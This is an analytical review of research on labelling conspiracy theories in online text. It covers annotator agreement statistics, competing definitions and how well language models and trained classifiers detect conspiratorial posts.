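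Mompelat and colleagues then added a rule that a document counts as conspiratorial only if specific expressions in it show the belief. Annotators were told not to check facts beyond noting obvious conflicts with mainstream coverage. They also received a list of supporting cues, such as capital letters and references to other conspiracy theories, but could not apply the label based on cues alone. Both disputed articles ended up labeled non-conspiratorial. Kappa rose to 0.70 on 20 new documents, then fell to 0.58 on 20 about the coronavirus.

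| Conspiracy documents | All five agreed | Four agreed | Three against two | Average agreement between pairs | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy Hook, first rules | 9 | 8 | 3 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Sandy Hook, revised rules | 14 | 3 | 3 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Coronavirus, revised rules | 12 | 5 | 3 | 81% | 0.58 |

The rise in agreement supports the case for better rules, but it came from fewer cases where a single annotator dissented. The number of three-to-two splits stayed the same. The samples are also small, and two more documents with a lone dissenter account for most of the later fall. The students had more practice by the second round, so the new wording may not explain the whole rise.

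The revised rule also narrowed the category, because an article by a well-known conspiracy theorist such as Alex Jones no longer counted unless its language showed belief. When Mompelat and colleagues annotated all the conspiracy documents on the two topics, 61.5% of the 364 about Sandy Hook and 41.3% of the 571 about the coronavirus qualified. This stricter selection might suit a linguist studying how believers write, but it would exclude an article relevant to someone tracing the rumour about the 35 homes.

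### Students, experts and negative scores

Hemm and colleagues gave conspiracy documents from LOCO to five graduate students who didn't know the research on conspiracy theories. After practising on 11 texts, the students answered twelve questions about each of 472 others, including whether it contained a conspiracy theory and which emotions it appealed to. Their agreement on whether a text contained a conspiracy theory had a kappa of 0.10. Four researchers with at least two years' experience in the field labelled 25 of the same texts and had a kappa of −0.12 on the same question.

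Scores like this can arise when nearly every answer is the same. For example, if 89 of the four experts' 100 answers were "yes" and each "no" was about a different text, pairs of experts would agree 78% of the time on average. That is less than the roughly 80.4% expected by chance, so kappa would be −0.12.

Hemm and colleagues therefore suggest reading the experts' negative scores as reasonably high agreement. That reading is generous, because if all four experts answered yes or no for every text, a kappa of −0.12 means raw agreement was at most about 79%. In the example, at least one person dissents on 11 of the 25 texts. The score is more clearly misleading for Mompelat and colleagues' first set of mainstream documents, where the annotators all agreed on 18 of 20 documents and still got −0.02.

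The alpha values are harder to explain. For the same question, they were 0.37 for the students and −0.71 for the four experts. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa should be almost equal when everybody labels every text, as they were in Mompelat and colleagues' study. With four people and complete answers, neither can fall below about −0.33, so either many answers were missing or the calculation was wrong.

This affects the third experiment too. Six experts labelled 10 texts using clearer guidelines and only three questions. Their kappa for whether a conspiracy theory was present was 0.403, which Hemm and colleagues consider far from reliable, but their alpha was 0.827, which is above even the strict 0.8 threshold. The study is weak evidence for any exact level of agreement.

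The experts' comments are more useful than their scores. One text reports new coronavirus cases in China and ends with a vitamin advertisement. An expert said it read like an excerpt from a news story. An article about Yellowstone's volcano and a NASA plan to cool it drew one comment that it "sounds like a movie plot" and another doubting whether it was a conspiracy theory or just a dispute.

A third text describes brainwashing experiments that the CIA funded at a Montreal institute in the 1950s. The Canadian government later paid $100,000 to the daughter of a woman who underwent them. The text then claims that the programme still exists under another name. An expert found the text difficult because it describes a real event in bombastic language and adds an offshoot that might not exist. Another text mentions the Illuminati, a supposed secret society, as if readers already knew about its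 mind control.

The experts never said they were guessing on the items flagged as controversial, but they were mostly "pretty sure" rather than "very certain". Hemm and colleagues conclude that disagreement comes from the phenomenon itself and not from an unclear scheme. Their examples only partly support this. A rule requiring an alleged plot would exclude the report on coronavirus cases, and a rule to disregard whether a claim is true would settle most of the trouble with the Montreal article. The Illuminati text is better evidence for their view because a reader has to supply the missing story, though a list of known theories like the one Diab and colleagues used would help there too.

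In *Mute Cods* (Laken, Marino and colleagues, 2026), even domain experts reached only moderate agreement when they labeled 5,750 Telegram messages in five languages for a conspiracist tone, particular theories and hate speech.

### Agreement on the message and on its parts

If the parts of a narrative decide whether it is a conspiracy theory, people who can identify the parts should agree on the label. Campana Piva and colleagues report much higher agreement on the parts than on whole messages:

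| Judgment | Mean Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Is the message conspiratorial? | 0.41 |
| Is it conspiratorial? (new channels) | 0.23 |
| Plan | 0.81 |
| Call to action | 0.75 |
| Out-group | 0.72 |
| Secret | 0.68 |
| In-group | 0.63 |

These span scores show that annotators who agree a message is conspiratorial tend to find the same plan and culprits in it. Annotators marked spans only after judging a message conspiratorial. If one said yes and the other no, the second had no spans to compare, so the most disputed messages probably dropped out of the calculation. The scores therefore don't show that these parts settle whether a message is conspiratorial.

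A better test would have annotators mark possible plans, secrets and groups in every message before anyone judged whether the message as a whole was a conspiracy theory. Researchers could then check whether the marks predict that judgment. PsyCoMark's data allow this kind of comparison for its own roles.

The message score of 0.41 also hides how often annotators disagree about positive cases. About a fifth of the labels in the Telegram corpus were positive, so suppose Anna and Ben each call 20% of 1,000 messages conspiratorial. By chance they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of them. A kappa of 0.41 then gives:

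pₒ = 0.68 + 0.41 × (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.81

They disagree on about 188 messages. Because each says "yes" equally often, the disagreements divide evenly.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: yes | 106 | 94 |
| Anna: no | 94 | 706 |

Anna and Ben each label 200 messages as conspiratorial, but only 106 messages get that label from both. Most of their 81% agreement consists of messages that neither considers conspiratorial. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), which describes a competition to classify claims about climate change, recommends reporting positive agreement for rare labels. This is twice the number of shared positives divided by the total number of positives the two annotators gave, here 212 / 400, or 53%.

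The rule for resolving disagreements would then have a large effect on the corpus. Of the 1,000 messages, 10.6% would count as conspiratorial if both annotators had to say yes, and 29.4% would if one yes were enough. Anna and Ben could both report that a fifth of messages contain conspiracy theories, even though only about half of the messages each flagged were also flagged by the other.

Agreement also varied between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.20. Scores one standard deviation either side of the mean would be about 0.21 and 0.61. Some students may have understood the scheme better than others, or some batches may have been harder.

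The score of 0.23 comes from a second session, in which 10 students judged 250 messages from unfamiliar channels while evaluating language models' answers. If each student again labeled 20% of the messages conspiratorial, a second student would agree with only about 38% of the first student's positive labels. Campana Piva and colleagues attribute the lower score to the new material and to the session's focus on evaluating models. Because either could be responsible, the result suggests that the scheme may be less reliable on new channels but doesn't isolate that effect.

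### Why the scores cannot rank the schemes

It would be convenient to choose whichever definition produced the highest agreement. But the studies differ in much more than their definitions.

| Study | Annotators | Texts compared | Preparation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mompelat and colleagues, revised rules | Five students | 20 per topic, from conspiracy websites | Earlier round and discussion | 0.70 and 0.58 |
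| Hemm and colleagues, students | Five students | 472, from conspiracy websites | Practice on 11 texts | 0.10 |
| Hemm and colleagues, final test | Six experts | 10, from conspiracy websites | Experts discussed earlier doubts | 0.40 |
| Diab and colleagues, pilot | Five trained coders | 50 Reddit posts | At least four hours of practice | 0.54 |
| Campana Piva and colleagues | 13 students | 2,077 Telegram messages | Workshop | 0.41 |

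Discussion can raise agreement considerably. *MAFALDA* (2023), a study of fallacies in arguments, cites earlier work on propaganda in which agreement on spans rose from 0.26 to 0.60 once annotators reconciled their answers. The linguists in Korenčić and colleagues' study met every week for months and reached an alpha of about 0.8 on conspiratorial messages. Students at a short workshop had far less time to develop shared habits.

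Those habits may also go beyond the written rules. In *Codes, Patterns and Shapes of Contemporary Online Antisemitism and Conspiracy Narratives*, Steffen, Mihaljević and colleagues (2023) studied German Telegram messages and defined conspiracy theories by an actor, a strategy and a goal. Their annotators resolved almost all the conflicts they discussed in a workshop, and pairs then reached a kappa of 0.70 on 445 messages. But some annotators had applied the label to messages with none of the three parts, such as ones calling the public "sheeple". The annotators also knew that the channels spread conspiracy theories, and a link to a familiar conspiracy site could sway them. In the final data, only 26% of the conspiratorial messages contained all three parts.

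The share of positive cases affects kappa even when annotators are equally accurate. Suppose two people each judge 90% of messages correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of messages in any corpus, but their kappa will be 0.64 if half the messages are conspiratorial and 0.39 if a tenth are. A score of 0.41 on ordinary channel traffic could therefore reflect as much skill as a much higher score on a balanced sample.

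Topic also affects agreement, as the coronavirus documents showed. To compare two schemes fairly, researchers would have to give similar annotators equal training and have them apply both schemes to the same texts.

### Keeping every annotator's label

Researchers who think the category depends on the reader prefer not to reduce every text to one answer. Hemm and colleagues want models to predict the range and distribution of annotators' answers. If three of five annotators say yes, a model can learn from a "soft label" of 0.6, whereas a majority vote would record only a yes.

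Soft labels, which preserve disagreement among annotators, could suit conspiracy theories because these often rely on readers to fill in what the text omits. A related task is finding enthymemes, arguments with an unstated premise. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the implicit cases, compared with 60.8% for one trained on majority votes. The models also had different training objectives, so the soft labels may not explain the whole gain. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), a study of subjective tasks, found smaller benefits. Soft labels slightly improved the match between a model's confidence and people's answers but hardly changed F1.

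Disagreement may also come from error, as when an annotator skips the last sentence of a message. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) warns of circular reasoning in which researchers infer from disagreement that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is genuine.

Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, call disagreement valid if it is replicable and reflects the text itself. It can arise because a text gives too little information (as with the bottled-water remark), because it supports several meanings at once, or because two labels fit the same meaning equally well. Steffen and colleagues' annotators had the last problem when they struggled to separate a plotter's strategy from the goal.

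If one group of readers splits evenly over a message, a second group with the same training should split in much the same way; otherwise, the first split may have come from carelessness. Hemm and colleagues' experts labelled texts that the students had already labelled, which would have allowed a rough check of this kind, but the study compares only the two groups' overall scores.

Keeping every reader's label lets others examine the disagreements. Campana Piva and colleagues released all of theirs, but two readers per message can show only agreement or an even split. Their 500 additional messages, with 10 annotations each, give a better measure of how much readers agree. *ConspirED* provides both the individual labels and a single adjudicated one, because a moderator eventually has to decide whether to act on a text.

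### Agreement without validity

High agreement would not prove that a definition was right, because annotators can learn to apply an arbitrary rule consistently. For example, a rule that labelled every message containing the word "elites" would produce almost perfect agreement. Baden and colleagues worry that researchers who keep narrowing their instructions until coders agree may be "buying reliability at the cost of validity". Mompelat and colleagues made this kind of trade when they revised their rule to exclude hints, which made hints easier to label.

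A very broad definition can also produce high agreement. *ACTI at EVALITA 2023* (Russo, Stoehr and Horta Ribeiro, 2023) describes a competition based on Italian Telegram comments. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.93 using a definition that covered texts interpreting events in a way that supports a conspiracy theory, and that could include texts that merely undermine commonly accepted views. One of the paper's examples is a hateful remark that calls feminism a spreading cancer. The remark mentions no plot, but the paper counts it because it subtly supports a theory that women's rights are destroying Western societies.

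Russo and colleagues also removed every comment on which the two annotators disagreed, so the competing programs never had to classify the cases that people found hardest.

The Conspiracy Frame could increase agreement in the same way. If all annotators learned to treat assaults by "non-white invaders" as plans, kappa might rise, but the corpus might also come to include many messages in which nobody alleges a conspiracy.

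## Can language models apply the definition?

Campana Piva and colleagues hoped that labelling the parts of a conspiracy theory would help software recognise conspiracy theories on any topic. Researchers can describe those parts in a prompt or train a model on texts in which people have marked them. Neither approach has yet made models much better at deciding whether a text is conspiratorial, although few of the tests isolate the effect of describing or marking the parts.

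### The Conspiracy Frame in a prompt

Campana Piva and colleagues tested two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They used one of three prompts instead of training either version on their Telegram corpus. The zero-shot prompt contained the definition, the threshold and a description of each element. The few-shot prompt added six messages with example answers. The frame-guided prompt also listed FrameNet frames for the plan and secret spans in those answers.

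On the annotated corpus, the three prompts had almost equal F1 scores for identifying conspiratorial messages. The zero-shot prompt had the best precision, by nine points. Adding examples raised recall by 14 or 15 points, so Llama found more of the conspiratorial messages but also mislabeled more of the others. The larger model's F1 was only 3.1 points higher.

The choice of examples may explain the false alarms. Four of the six are conspiratorial, compared with about a fifth of the corpus. These four include the Justice Department's announcement and the complaint about fast-track courts. In the other two, the writers only ask people to tag an account or share a link. Llama therefore had no example of a political accusation that is not a conspiracy theory.

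Examples helped more with marking the elements. The zero-shot prompt did worst on all five, and F1 for the secret was 15 or 16 points lower than with the other two prompts. The instructions describe secrecy with phrases such as "covert" and "hidden agenda", but the answers in the examples mark "buy into" and "they can't do the same with illegals" as the secret. A model that followed the instructions closely would miss spans like these, so the examples may have taught Llama the annotators' looser practice.

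All three prompts contained the definition and the threshold, so the experiment shows what examples and FrameNet hints add to the definition, but not whether the definition itself helps. To test that, the researchers would also have needed to ask the models simply whether the message was a conspiracy theory.

### What the FrameNet hints added

The hints came from the program that matched each word in the plan and secret spans to a frame. They appear only beside the four conspiratorial examples, and Llama received none for the message it had to label. Some are misleading and seem unlikely to help a model recognise a plot. They include Operate_vehicle for driving internet traffic to imitation domains and Setting_fire for lighting up the Brandenburg Gate.

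On the annotated corpus, the hints made no clear difference to classification. They raised F1 by 3.6 points for the in-group and 1 point for the call to action, and lowered it by 1 point for the out-group.

Campana Piva and colleagues then ran the models on 2,500 messages from 15 unfamiliar Telegram channels. Students judged whether 250 of these were conspiratorial, and for another 250 they chose the best and worst of four sets of spans. The researchers turned the judgments into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Two prompts start with 1,000 points each and play a "game" on every message. If their ratings are R₁ and R₂, the first prompt's expected score is:

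E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

Its rating then changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that scales the change. Because late games affect the final rating more than early ones, the order of the games can change the winner. The researchers therefore replayed the games in 1,000 random orders.

With the larger model, the frame-guided prompt finished ahead of the few-shot prompt in 830 of 1,000 orders for classification but in only 213 for spans. These figures count orders, not messages or votes. All the orders reuse the same judgments, so they add no evidence about which prompt is better, and a small lead could produce a figure like 830. By comparison, the larger model beat the smaller one in 998 orders for classification and 982 for spans.

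The classification result also rests on judgments with low agreement (a kappa of 0.23). Agreement on spans was much higher, at 0.69 for the best set and 0.62 for the worst. Students preferred the spans produced without the hints, even though the hints describe the words inside spans and one would expect them to help there.

It is also unclear which prompt the researchers used for comparison. They name the few-shot prompt in their results but the zero-shot prompt in their description of the method. If they used the zero-shot prompt, the comparison would measure the effect of the six examples as well as the hints. Either way, an Elo rating only ranks the prompts and doesn't show how often Llama was right on the new channels.

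Two of the researchers reviewed 60 cases in which students preferred one set of spans. Students usually chose the more complete set, which sometimes came from the frame-guided prompt and sometimes from the few-shot prompt. For a message about dormant pathogens, only the frame-guided output included the 5G signal that supposedly activates them. For a message about the origins of COVID-19, only the few-shot output included both the secret commissioning of a paper and the censorship of debate.

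The researchers also found that the frames Ingest_substance and Firefighting were more characteristic of the spans Llama marked than of those humans marked. They interpret the two frames as metaphors of contagion and war, but the words that triggered the frames include "take", "use", "fight" and "control", which are common in all kinds of political writing.

### A plain question against step-by-step rules

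Diab and colleagues had already run something close to the missing comparison in September 2023, using GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model. One prompt asked whether a Reddit post described a conspiracy theory. Another turned their annotation rules into steps: extract the main claim, decide whether it was a known conspiracy theory or suggested a hidden plan, decide whether the writer supported it, and answer yes or no.

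The researchers tried both prompts with and without labelled examples. They added the examples in pairs, one conspiratorial and one not, choosing posts similar to the one being classified.

| Pairs of examples | F1, plain question | F1, step-by-step rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.726 | 0.653 |
| 1 | 0.708 | 0.713 |
| 3 | 0.717 | 0.703 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 0.694 |

Without examples, the rules made GPT-3.5's labels match the annotators' less well. The model had presumably learned the ordinary meaning of "conspiracy theory" from its training data, and that meaning matched the annotators' labels better than its attempt to follow the four rules. Adding a single pair of examples eliminated the difference. The prompt that contained the definition also made the model work in steps, so either change could have caused the drop. A newer model might follow the steps more reliably.

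With a third prompt, which asked GPT-3.5 to justify its answer, adding five pairs of examples again raised recall, from 76% to 86%, and lowered precision, from 69% to 59%. At those rates, GPT-3.5 would flag about 365 of the 750 labelled posts with the examples and about 272 without them. Annotators had labelled 248 as conspiratorial.

RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on their labels, did about as well as GPT-3.5, with an F1 of 0.714. It learned the annotators' rules from examples, not written instructions. This classifier labelled about a third of the posts on Reddit's conspiracy forums as conspiracy theories. In testing, three in ten of the posts it flagged were false alarms (70% precision), and it missed about a quarter of the actual conspiracy theories (74% recall). These errors nearly cancel out in a total, so correcting for them changes the estimate only from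 31% to about 30%, assuming that the error rates were the same across all the forums. They still affect individual writers, whose posts may be wrongly labelled.

### Roles and verdicts in PsyCoMark

The organisers of PsyCoMark asked teams to recognise "the structure of conspiratorial thought" as well as its topics. Teams could mark the five roles (actor, action, effect, victim and evidence) in a text, decide whether the text was conspiratorial, or do both. Their results show how much success at one task depends on success at the other.

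Official scoring of the yes-or-no decision excluded texts that annotators had labelled "Can't tell", which made up about 18% of the collection and included many of the hardest cases. *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* reports that 608 texts were scored, whereas Spanakis and colleagues count 938 in the test set. About a third of the test texts were therefore not scored, so either "Can't tell" was more common in the test set than in the whole collection or some texts were missing for another reason. The UCSC program scored 0.77 on the official test but only 0.67 on its developers' own validation texts, where it also had to recognise "Can't tell".

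Programs were poor at finding the roles. PsyCoMark's *Baselines & Evaluation* gives an F1 of about 0.20 for the organisers' simple model. The Santa Cruz program came seventh with 0.23. Spanakis and colleagues' system came tenth with 0.21, within 0.05 of the winner. The Santa Cruz program did best on actors (0.37) and victims (0.28), which are usually names or short phrases, and worst on effects (0.14).

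Strict scoring accounts for some of this. According to the Santa Cruz team, a span counted as correct only if it shared at least half of the words in the two spans combined with the annotator's span. Their program marked "April 5 statement" as evidence where the annotator had marked "statement". The two spans share one word out of three, so the answer counted as wrong, although most readers would consider it close enough. But a looser rule wouldn't make every answer correct. The program found 68% of the actors on the test set, and only about a quarter of the spans it labelled as actors were correct.

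Entries did much better at deciding whether a text was conspiratorial. In the unofficial ranking that Macko reproduces, the top three of 52 entries scored 0.89, 0.87 and 0.86, and the next 47 scored between 0.71 and 0.80. These are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". The ranking doesn't show how the winning team, NJUST_KMG, scored so much higher than most other entries, or whether it used the roles.

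The methods of several lower-ranked teams are known:

| Entry | Use of the five roles in the decision | Rank | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macko | None | 8 | 0.78 |
| *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* | None | 12 | 0.77 |
| Spanakis and colleagues | The model received spans marked by another part of the system | 24 | 0.75 |

The Santa Cruz team trained separate models for the two tasks and passed no information between them. Their decision model took only the text as input, and it ranked above a system that also used the roles. Macko's score may be partly due to the test texts, because he used them for self-training. But even a version of DeBERTa, a model with less than half a billion parameters, scored 0.75 in his tests.

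The organisers' baselines provide the most direct evidence that roles can help. DistilBERT, a small model, scored about 0.63 when trained on the texts alone and 0.67 when the texts also contained special tokens for the markers. The organisers don't specify which texts they tested it on, or whether the markers came from people or from a program. The source of the markers matters because a program that finds roles with an F1 of 0.2 supplies mostly wrong information.

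Two other teams found little benefit from adding features to a language model. Carabas, Nacu and colleagues (*psy detectives at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, 2026) built a vocabulary from the marked spans and found that features based only on markers were easy to interpret but weak. Using the markers to relabel uncertain texts didn't improve the results. Rabehi, Plenk and Han (*Team Macaroni at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, 2026) added surface features of the language instead of roles and saw no consistent gain. Both teams scored close to Macko's small model, at 0.75 and 0.76.

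### A news report with all five roles

The text about Germany and the vaccine supply helps explain why the roles add so little. It is not conspiratorial, yet annotators marked all five roles in it: an actor, an action, a victim, an effect ("disproportionately") and evidence (part of "according to a report"). The conspiratorial text about Jeffrey's supposed suicide also has all five.

Most political news describes someone doing something to someone else, and reporters usually cite a source. A program that only checked for an actor, an action, a target and a source would treat a news report and a conspiracy theory alike.

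The Conspiracy Frame's elements might work better than PsyCoMark's because they include a label for secrecy. But the Telegram corpus has spans only in conspiratorial messages, so a model trained on it would have no labeled examples of out-groups or in-groups in ordinary complaints.

### Reporting, criticism and sarcasm

Spanakis and colleagues designed their system to avoid the "Reporter Trap" of mistaking reports of conspiracy theories for support. Four copies of GPT-5.2 examine each text separately. One argues that the writer endorses a conspiracy theory, another argues against this, a third checks what the text literally claims, and a fourth looks at the writer's tone and certainty. A fifth copy weighs their votes and answers "no" when the evidence is unclear.

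The copies also receive labelled examples, including non-conspiratorial texts that contain the vocabulary of the five roles. Including these near misses is sensible because the roles occur in both conspiratorial and non-conspiratorial texts, and the model would otherwise misclassify them. The examples cut the false alarm rate from 16% to 8%, but the development set had only 100 texts, so the difference was at most eight texts.

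A single GPT-5.2 prompt without examples scored a macro F1 of 0.53 on the same 100 texts, barely better than guessing. The full system scored 0.79 on those texts and 0.75 on the official test. The two versions differ in so many ways that the gain can't be credited to the roles. The full system only matched a small trained model, though it used nearly eight times as much text per decision as the single prompt and took 29 seconds instead of 5.

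Diab and colleagues' review of GPT-3.5's justifications shows how such errors arise. The model labelled the bare headline "Michael Flynn Calls for Trump to Declare Martial Law" a conspiracy theory, partly because Flynn was a former high-ranking officer. Another post gave Infowars, Alex Jones's website, as its source for a reporter's death, and the model's justification cited the site's reputation. Both justifications relied on associations with a name, though neither post explicitly alleged a plot.

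Models also had trouble with criticism. One writer blamed peer review for corruption in science and censorship in the media, and complained that a minority controls public debate. The annotators considered this an opinion about how science works, but GPT-3.5 inferred a deliberate effort to suppress original ideas. The writer's words about control give that reading some support. Schlicht and colleagues tested several models on posts about epidemics and found that they also tended to misclassify political criticism. Classifiers trained on Korenčić and colleagues' corpus made the same mistake, even though they had a category for such criticism.

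GPT-3.5 also misread sarcasm, taking the post about humouring QAnon supporters as a sincere claim that Trump was still president. Schlicht and colleagues found errors on satire and irony too.

GPT-3.5 also missed theories that writers only implied. One post asked how Marxism could take over so many countries without people noticing. The annotators recognised an allusion to the theory of "Cultural Marxism", but the model treated the post as only a question about political ideas. Another post mentioned an earthquake in Turkey, an attack in France and the world's outrage at the French president. The annotators decided that the writer was blaming France for the earthquake, while GPT-3.5 identified no hidden plot. The annotators' reading of this second post requires more guesswork than the model's, so some of GPT-3.5's "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

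### Keywords and new topics

A model may also learn to recognise the names of familiar theories instead of the claims people make about them. Diab and colleagues found this tendency in RoBERTa, which flagged a post that insulted both QAnon and Biden supporters. It missed a less familiar story in which vaccines alter human genes and today's population is the last of the old world.

A program that uses only the frequencies of words in each post can do fairly well on some collections. Schlicht and colleagues compared such a program with RoBERTa. On COVID-19 posts, the program had an F1 of 0.76 and RoBERTa 0.82. On monkeypox posts, the scores were 0.54 and 0.66. The researchers suspect that the COVID-19 posts were unusually easy to classify because the creators of that collection had gathered them with keywords.

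In the same study, RoBERTa trained only on COVID-19 posts found 71% of the monkeypox conspiracy theories, but just 43% of the posts it flagged were actually conspiracy theories. Adding Zika posts to the training data raised that share to 56%. Models trained on posts about Ebola and Zika did poorly on COVID-19 posts containing typical conspiracy vocabulary, except for posts with "agenda" or "nwo" (New World Order). These two terms appear in theories about many subjects, so they remained useful when the names of the disease and the villains changed.

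A model can miss more conspiracy theories when it is used on a different website from the one it was trained on. When Diab and colleagues ran their Reddit-trained RoBERTa on Twitter posts about four topics, 91% of the posts it flagged were conspiracy theories, but it found only 56% of the conspiracy theories. Its F1 score of 0.69 was still close to the 0.75 of a model trained on those Twitter posts.

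Large language models need no training on a particular epidemic, which may make them less dependent on its vocabulary. Schlicht and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral a definition of a conspiracy theory but no examples. Each model's performance varied between diseases, but their combined answers consistently matched or slightly beat models trained on the same disease. The best F1 scores in the study were about 0.65 for Ebola, 0.70 for Zika and 0.72 for monkeypox, slightly above the agreement between human annotators. But the language models' original training data probably covered all four epidemics, so the study didn't test them on a disease that was new to them.

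Schlicht and colleagues report that language models without task-specific training were also competitive with trained ones in studies of German Telegram messages (Pustet and colleagues, 2024) and TikTok video transcripts (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025). Spanakis and colleagues, however, cite the Telegram study as evidence that such models often rely on topical shortcuts. A model can therefore score well on a collection of texts while still responding to their topic.

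The signals differ between communities as well as topics. In *Among Us*, Corso, Russo and colleagues (2026) studied the language of conspiracy theorists on mainstream Reddit forums and concluded that a single detection method won't work well across those forums.

Researchers could test whether structural labels make models less dependent on vocabulary by training two models on the same vaccine posts, one with yes-or-no labels and the other with the posts' plans, groups and secrets marked. They could then run both models on posts about elections. Campana Piva and colleagues used prompts instead of training. PsyCoMark's texts cover many topics, but the training and test texts come from the same collection, so a program could have learned much of the relevant vocabulary during training.
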